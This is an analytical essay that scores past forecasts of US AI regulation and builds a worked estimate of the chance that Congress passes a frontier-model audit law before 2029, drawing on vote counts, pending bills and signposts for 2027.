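The table also leaves out the workshop's questions about statements by politicians and executives, since those aren't government action. Forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, including all those about 2026, have no score. Metaculus's series on AI regulation alone has 42 questions, so a complete list of forecasts might well give a different average.

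### Two simple rivals

The first baseline forecast is always that no new rule will take effect. It scores 0 on each of the ten questions that resolved "no" and 1 on each of the four that resolved "yes", for an average of 0.29.

The second rival uses a base rate. Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "no", so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have answered 30% every time. (The table's own rate is 4 in 14, or 29%, but nobody knew that in advance.)

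| | As scored | If the export-control question is a "no" | Six events weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasts | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Always 0% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Always 30% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In the middle column, a control counts only if it bound someone. The Commerce Department never enforced its January 2025 controls on model weights, so the answer there is "no". The score for the 75% forecast then worsens from 0.06 to 0.56, and the crowds do slightly worse than someone who forecast 30% on every question.

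The last column addresses a separate problem, that many of the questions' outcomes shared causes. Five questions resolved "no" because the federal government chose not to regulate developers in 2025. Four more depended on what the Commerce Department did about exports, and two on what the Biden administration put into its rules. The other three depended on governors' decisions on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That makes six separate causes at most, and perhaps fewer, because SB 53 grew out of the veto of SB 1047.

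Nothing in the table suggests poor calibration. The probabilities add up to 3.4 expected events, and four happened. If the fourteen probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the expected score would be 0.14, close to the actual 0.15. But the table has too few questions to test calibration well. None of the six forecasts at or below 10% came true. Even if the crowds were badly overconfident and such events really happened a quarter of the time, six independent questions would all resolve "no" 18% of the time (0.75⁶). The six questions cover only three events, and none of three independent events would happen 42% of the time.

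### Studies of AI questions on Metaculus

Forecasts scored worse on a larger set of questions. In 2023 Metaculus examined all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The crowd's median forecast, averaged over each question's life, had a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus's own method of combining forecasts, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

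Metaculus was responding to a critic who had called its AI forecasts "near chance" because they scored 0.237 on a smaller sample. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.207 does look close to chance. Metaculus replied that a score depends on how hard the questions are. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to score worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

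The reply shows convincingly that 64 questions are too few to prove the crowd was badly calibrated, but the sample is too small to prove good calibration either. A commenter asked for the data because Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result.

The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats all values in the allowed range as equally likely.

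AI seems to be one of the harder subjects. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reports an average score of 0.126 across all subjects, while most category averages fall between 0.037 and 0.450. It warns against assuming that overall accuracy carries over to any one category. The same caution applies within AI, because the 64 questions mix legislation and export bans with company strategy and technical progress, and Metaculus gives no separate score for the legal ones. The newer Metaculus report behind the 30% base rate compares forecasting bots with professionals across all subjects, so it doesn't provide that score either.

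Half of the fourteen forecasts gave probabilities of 21% or lower on questions that resolved "no", which lowers the average score regardless of the forecasters' skill. The average score of 0.15 is therefore not evidence that regulation is easier to forecast than the rest of AI.

### The State of AI Report's predictions

Each October the State of AI Report, a review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The predictions don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident the forecasters were in the ones that missed.

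Seven of the 69 predictions have the label "policy". The table gives the six about governments, with the grades from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). (The seventh, a hit, was about how AI companies collect data.)

| Year | Prediction for the next twelve months | Own grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected US, UK or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | Louder calls for regulation, but no backing for this approach |
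| 2023 | An investigation of a generative AI media company for misuse in the 2024 US election campaign | Partial | "Not yet, but there's still time" |
| 2023 | US or UK competition officials investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit | Both did |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Summit commitments stayed voluntary |
| 2024 | Early enforcement of the EU AI Act is softer than expected | Partial | Phased duties and a voluntary code first |
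| 2025 | Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | An order, but no such ruling |

The second grade is hard to defend, because the report defines a "partial" as a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, and here the predicted event hadn't happened.

The last grade can be checked against criteria the report published beforehand. The order of December 2025 met part of the prediction within two months. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* then said that a clean hit also required a Supreme Court ruling against the order, and that lower-court injunctions would support a grade of partial. If the federal lawsuits succeeded or didn't reach the Court in time, the prediction would count as a miss. In October 2026 the report found no Supreme Court ruling against the order and cited no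 lower-court injunction, yet it graded the prediction as partial.

The first half of the prediction was also only roughly right. Baker Botts, a law firm, points out that the order doesn't itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law. After the Senate had rejected the moratorium, the report correctly predicted that the President would probably pursue the same aim by executive action. That was good forecasting, and a narrower prediction would have counted as fully correct.

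Traders also bet on the grade, and Manifold's *SOAI#10* market stood at 82% in April 2026. Its title shortened the prediction to an "unconstitutional executive order" and left out the Supreme Court. One buyer explained that the order "explicitly preempts state AI laws", which Baker Botts says it does not do. The market allows only "yes" or "no", so a partial grade doesn't settle it.

The *State of AI Report*'s policy predictions score 64% under its own grades, with half credit for partly correct ones. Counting the two doubtful partials as misses lowers that to 50%. The report says it predicts technology and its builders better than it predicts governments, but in its July 2026 figures policy scored 67% and research 63%. Geopolitics was the weak category, at 38% on four predictions. Each category has too few predictions for these gaps to mean much. The newest edition, *The State of AI Report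 2026* (Benaich, 2026), came out on 8 October, and none of its nine open predictions is about government oversight of frontier models.

### Three scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest forecast about the American government. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* he wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", with the leading researchers brought under national security control. This could still come true by the end of 2028. He was right that the security agencies would become involved, since the NSA's director now decides which models count as covered frontier models. But the models still belong to private companies, and officials said in October 2026 that industry would remain primarily responsible for managing risk.

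The research group Convergence Analysis answered him the same year in *Soft Nationalization*. The group thought a new Manhattan Project unlikely and expected the government to take control of AI companies step by step, through regulation and other tools short of ownership. The events of June 2026 fit this forecast much better, since Commerce dictated who could use Anthropic's models but owned no part of the company. However, the forecast gave no dates, so it is hard to prove wrong. The essay also describes control that keeps growing, whereas Commerce gave up most of its control within three weeks.

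*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional leading AI company. In the story, the Defense Department quietly begins contracting with the company directly in late 2026. The real department contracted with AI companies much sooner and in public, signing agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in summer 2025. It later labelled one of the four a supply chain risk, which the story did not include. The story's main step in oversight comes in October 2027, when a leaked memo about a misaligned model leads to a joint committee of officials and company managers. That date is still ahead, but the real incidents of July 2026 came fifteen months before it, and the government's response left companies in charge.

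In early 2026, the scenario's writers graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as they forecast. Those predictions were mostly about AI's abilities, computing power and revenue, so the grade is little help in judging the passages on government.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

In 2025, the crowds in the table put the chance of Congress passing qualifying legislation at 4% and 5%, and it passed none. The common explanation that forecasters expect too much of Congress therefore doesn't apply to these crowds.

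Individuals have been more hopeful. In *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond bet that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" by 10 January 2025. He would receive $400 if it did and pay $800 if it did not, so he could expect to make money only if he put the chance above two-thirds. Yet he wrote in the essay that the chance "may not be high in absolute terms", and he may have accepted poor odds to make a point. He seems to have lost, because Congress passed nothing usually described as major AI regulation in that time, although the bet's terms covered subjects as broad as privacy.

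Hammond's argument was better than the odds he gave. He thought base rates mislead because Congress does little for long periods and then moves suddenly, as when it passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He added that if everyone expects Congress to do nothing, the expectation can be self-fulfilling. His account of Congress resembles punctuated equilibrium and has the same weakness as a forecasting tool, since it can't be used to predict when Congress will act. Hammond also mentioned in passing that the White House and the Bureau of Industry and Security could act without Congress, and they eventually did.

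Betting markets may soon provide a better test. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* was priced at 32% in March 2026. Polymarket's similar question fell from 28% in mid-May to 9% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. If both resolve "no", they will be the first sign in these data of a crowd overestimating the chance that Congress would pass a law. But laws far narrower than a frontier safety statute would also resolve both questions "yes", so traders may have been expecting one of those.

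The second explanation, that forecasters expect too little of the executive branch, fits the workshop's 15% for a reporting duty but fits the other questions badly. Seven rows in the table depended mainly on the President or his agencies. Their probabilities add up to 2.2 expected events, and two happened. The forecasters were too low on reporting but too high on new export controls. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 is the strongest evidence for this explanation, but it came after every deadline. Had it arrived six months earlier, the 7% forecast of a ban on all foreign users would probably have scored much worse, 0.86 instead of 0.005.

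The forecasts underestimated state legislation by more. The probabilities for the three governors' decisions add up to 1.0, so the forecasts implied one law would pass, but two did. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, though the 25% forecast for New York was the second-worst in the table.

The evidence best supports the third explanation, that question writers choose criteria that don't cover the instrument a government uses. Small changes in wording would reverse three of the fourteen outcomes. If the workshop had required the reporting duty to be in force at the deadline, its worst forecast would have scored 0.02. If the export-control question had required enforcement, one of the better forecasts would have become one of the worst. And if the background text of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had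 not ruled out the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a strict reader could have resolved the question "yes", and a 4% forecast would have scored 0.92.

Listing more instruments only partly solves the problem. Manifold's question on limits to large training runs by 2025 accepted executive orders and agency rules as well as statutes. But its text used the word "restrictions", described these as a moratorium, and gave as one example penalties for training a large model without meeting governance requirements. A lenient judge could have counted the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, but the market resolved "no".

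A Brier score can't detect this kind of error, because it rewards a "no" on a question that overlooks the relevant instrument.

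## A worked forecast for federal law after December 2026

A federal law requiring safety tests or outside audits of frontier models has roughly a one-in-five chance of passing before January 2029. This estimate depends on judgements about Congress and President Trump, and other defensible judgements give estimates from 5% to 45%. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will need four Republican senators to pass a bill and many more Republicans to override a veto.

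### Oversight levels since 2023

| Half-year | Federal peak | Federal standing | Highest state standing | Basis for the federal figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No action on frontier developers |
| July–December 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Biden's order |
| January–June 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Reports under the order |
| July–December 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | The same |
| January–June 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Trump revoked the order on 20 January |
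| July–December 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Voluntary commitments |
| January–June 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Commerce's letter to Anthropic |
| July–December 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 | FTC demands for documents |

The federal standing level has risen once and fallen once in four years, which is not a trend. The peaks look more like one, since a straight line fitted to them rises by about 0.3 of a level per half-year. But roughly three-quarters of that slope comes from the letter to Anthropic. (The levels are ranks, so the slope is only a rough guide.)

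The 1s in 2025 are based on promises made to the Biden administration. The run of 2s would start in January 2024 if Biden's order were counted from when Commerce first demanded reports.

Every federal figure above zero came from the President, his agencies or companies' promises to them, so the series is little help in predicting what Congress will do. A statute that required audits would raise the federal standing level from 1 to at least 3.

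### What would count

The full question is: will a federal statute that requires safety testing or outside audits of frontier models become law before 1 January 2029?

Any statute counts, even a few paragraphs in a defence or spending bill, whether Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The forecast uses the date the statute becomes law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so a version signed in December 2028 would count even though its main duties would not begin until mid-2030.

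The statute must require at least one private developer to have a frontier model tested for dangerous abilities, or to let an outside body audit its safety practices. A statute that only lets officials require such tests also counts, because otherwise the answer would depend on how quickly an agency wrote its rules. The threshold for a "frontier model" can be either one based on capability or the one in the FRONTIER Act, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives as more than 10^26 training operations.

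Executive orders, agency rules and letters to companies do not count. A law that only requires an off switch, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, does not count either, and neither does one that bans superintelligence without requiring any tests. The question names no bill because two proposals are called the SAFE AI Act, one from three House members and the other part of a plan by Senator Mark Warner.

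The deadline falls two days before the next Congress ends, and Congress passes much of its legislation in its final weeks. Between 2017 and 2025, Congress overrode only one veto, of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. A bill that became law on the same date in 2029 would miss the deadline by a day.

### The new Congress

In the count that Lau and colleagues published on 1 December, Republicans have 173 House seats and 44 Senate seats. Democrats have 259 House seats, which brings the House total to 432, three short of the full 435.

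Voters cared about AI, but it is unclear which aspects concerned them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Voters angry about electricity bills could have given the same poll answer as voters afraid of losing control of AI, but only those afraid of losing control are asking for audits of frontier models.

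Several people who will run the new Congress have already said what they want. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would have a federal standards agency write safety standards for the riskiest systems. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent auditors would check developers against the standards before a release. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, won a House seat. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

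Democrats have not agreed on who should write the law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint House-Senate committee, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer.

### The three bills and preemption

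| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Adam Schiff (D) |
| Chamber | House | House, not yet introduced | Senate |
| Who tests or audits | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Main constraint on developers | Audits and incident reports, without binding federal safety standards | Government-set safety standards | Approval before release |
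| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three are at level 4 on the oversight scale because they include the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's audits alone would put it at level 3, but the version introduced in July also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Any of the three would resolve the question "yes".

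The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would let officials require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would let officials ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The bill is also the least finished. Beyer says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

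The treatment of state laws changed completely in six months. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

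Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

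The lack of preemption is the main obstacle to a deal. Republicans and the industry wanted it more than anything else in a federal law, and Democrats removed it just as they won a majority that still needs Republican votes to pass one. Restoring it would lose Democratic support. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that their minimum terms were binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and no replacement of strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

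A compromise is still possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a technology lobbyist said companies wanted one consistent national standard, not preemption for its own sake. A privacy advocate on the same panel suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. Such a law would give companies much of the consistency they want, but would hold them to the strictest state's standard.

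### Chip rules in the defence bill

Congress is using the annual defence authorization bill to tighten controls on selling AI chips to China, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues list four bills whose language members want to include. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Jeffries and the current Speaker, Mike Johnson, supported adding chip restrictions to the final text.

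The chip rules would not resolve the question, because they don't require anyone to test a model. They would still show whether Congress can use the defence bill to impose an AI policy that the President doesn't want, because the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Congress will normally pass two more defence bills before the question closes, one in late 2027 and one in late 2028.

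### The votes

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 to end debate |
| Republicans needed to pass it | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

These figures assume that everyone votes and no Democrat defects. House leaders can lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill, but in the Senate each Democratic defection requires another Republican vote. If Democrats win all three missing House seats, they will need only 28 House Republicans to override a veto. An override is still harder in the Senate, where it takes a quarter of the Republicans (11), than in the House, where it takes about 18% (31).

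At least six House Republicans have sponsored or announced AI safety bills this year: Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Maloy, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler. Moran's and Lawler's bills would not count here. In the Senate, John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on a revived safety bill in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Josh Hawley has co-written a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Four Republican votes in the Senate therefore look possible, but the eleven needed to override a Republican President's veto would be much harder to find.

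### Low, middle and high estimates

A bill can pass on its own or inside a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. For a separate bill, the chance is

A = h × s × [g + (1 − g)v]

Here h is the chance that the House passes a qualifying bill, and s is the chance that the Senate then passes it too. If both do, g is the chance that Trump signs it or lets it become law, and v is the chance that Congress overrides him if he vetoes it. The other route adds

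P = A + (1 − A)m

where m is the chance that qualifying text becomes law inside a defence or spending bill if no separate bill passes.

The inputs in the next table are illustrative judgements. The last column shows how much the middle estimate changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Range of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
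| House passes a bill (h) | 60% | 80% | 95% | 16% to 21% |
| Senate passes it too (s) | 15% | 30% | 50% | 13% to 26% |
| Trump accepts it (g) | 20% | 45% | 70% | 13% to 24% |
| Congress overrides a veto (v) | 2% | 5% | 15% | 18% to 20% |
| Text passes inside another bill (m) | 3% | 8% | 15% | 14% to 25% |
| **Result (P)** | **5%** | **19%** | **45%** | |

In the middle case, both chambers pass a bill 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3). A bill that passes both becomes law 48% of the time, so the chance of enactment by this route is 11.5%. The route through another bill adds 7 percentage points.

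The value for g applies only to a bill that already has the support of at least four Republican senators, probably because its sponsors had added something Trump wanted or because he had stopped objecting. It may therefore look high for a President who opposes binding rules. The value for v is low partly because Congress could send Trump a bill in its last days and then adjourn. He may then be able to block the bill by not signing it, which would leave no veto to override.

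The Senate vote is the most important of the five inputs. The House vote has the same weight in the formula but is less uncertain.

But the inputs are not independent. If Trump dropped his opposition, more Republican senators would vote for a bill, he would be more likely to sign it, and negotiators could leave the text in a defence bill. With s, g and m at their low values and the other inputs at their middle values, the forecast is 6%. With all three at their high values, it is 39%. If c is the chance that he drops his opposition, the forecast is about 6% plus 33 points times c. The middle estimate of 19% therefore corresponds to a chance of about 40%. A 20% chance would give a forecast of about 12%.

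Base rates give similar numbers. If 2026 ends without such a law, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the following two years at 29% counting from 2023, or 14% counting from 2016. The comparison with online privacy law gives 7%.

### Why the number could be higher or lower

The best argument for a higher number is that the parts of a deal already exist and a defeated party may want one. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, so a law requiring them to keep doing so would add little to their obligations. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would provide for independent testing and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and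 suggests that the election result could push the administration and congressional Republicans to reconsider. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Trump has also been less consistent than his speeches suggest. His administration has blocked one company's models and told every company to report incidents. It objects to being bound by Congress at least as much as to controlling developers. He might accept a statute that mainly confirmed powers the Commerce Department already claims, and the SAFE AI Act would give emergency authority to his Commerce Secretary.

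His own statements are the first reason for a lower number. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* notes that he has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. Industry support for audits is also uncertain. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a policy director at the trade group NetChoice said the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk.

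Democrats also disagree about what they want. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Another House Democrat wants both on "day 1" (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Pramila Jayapal would require federal charters and safety testing, and would separate companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Most of these members would probably still vote for a weaker bill, but agreeing on one takes time, and attention will turn to the presidential election by early 2028.

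Congress could also respond to voters without regulating frontier models. According to the National Law Review, bills on children's online safety and chip exports have the best odds of becoming law. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Members could cite any of these measures as action on AI, but none would count toward this forecast.

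The dispute over preemption is the most convincing reason for a lower forecast, because it would remain even if Washington became more willing to regulate AI. A President who accepted audits would probably still want limits on state laws in return, and many Democrats have promised not to agree to any.

### The Metaculus question to 2029

Metaculus has a similar question on whether the United States will adopt a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" by 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. The forecast was 35% in mid-August 2025 and no higher eleven days later, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). No later figure is known.

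That is nearly twice the middle estimate here, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The Metaculus question also covers executive orders and agency rules, and it isn't limited to frontier models. If a qualifying statute has a 19% chance and a qualifying order or rule has an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 35%. The Metaculus deadline is also 19 days later, which allows time for a last-minute order by an outgoing President.

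The Metaculus figure is also old. Forecasters gave it when almost three and a half years remained, compared with about two now, and a forecast should normally fall as time passes and nothing happens. But they did not know about the directive to Anthropic, the attack on Hugging Face or the Democratic victory. The 35% is useful mainly as a check that 19% isn't absurd.

### Signposts for 2027

| Date | What to check | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
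|---|---|---|---|
| By early January | Chip rules in the defence bill | They become law despite White House objections | Negotiators drop them |
| January | Sponsors of reintroduced bills | Four or more Republican senators back required audits | Only Democrats sign |
| 31 January | The accord's deadlines | Companies miss them | All six companies comply |
| About 1 February | Report of the Super Intelligence Force | It recommends required tests or audits | It finds existing powers sufficient |
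| Summer | Committee versions of the next defence bill | Either chamber includes required audits | Neither does |
| 31 December | Floor votes in Congress's first year | A Senate vote to end debate, even if it narrowly fails | No floor vote in either chamber |

The accord's deadlines are the weakest of these signs. If all six companies comply, Congress may feel less pressure to act, but the industry will also have less reason to fight a law requiring what it already does.

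Republican sponsors of the bills are probably the best early sign, because their support directly affects the Senate vote. Another serious incident would matter at any time, particularly if it harmed the public. Hearings should change the forecast very little, because Democrats will hold many of them whether or not a law is coming.

The lack of a floor vote by the end of 2027 should lower the estimate only moderately, since most laws pass in a Congress's second year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Senate votes on ending debate by then in half of the cases where a law eventually passes and in a tenth of the cases where none does. Such a vote would raise the estimate from 19% to 54%, and the lack of one would lower it to 12%.
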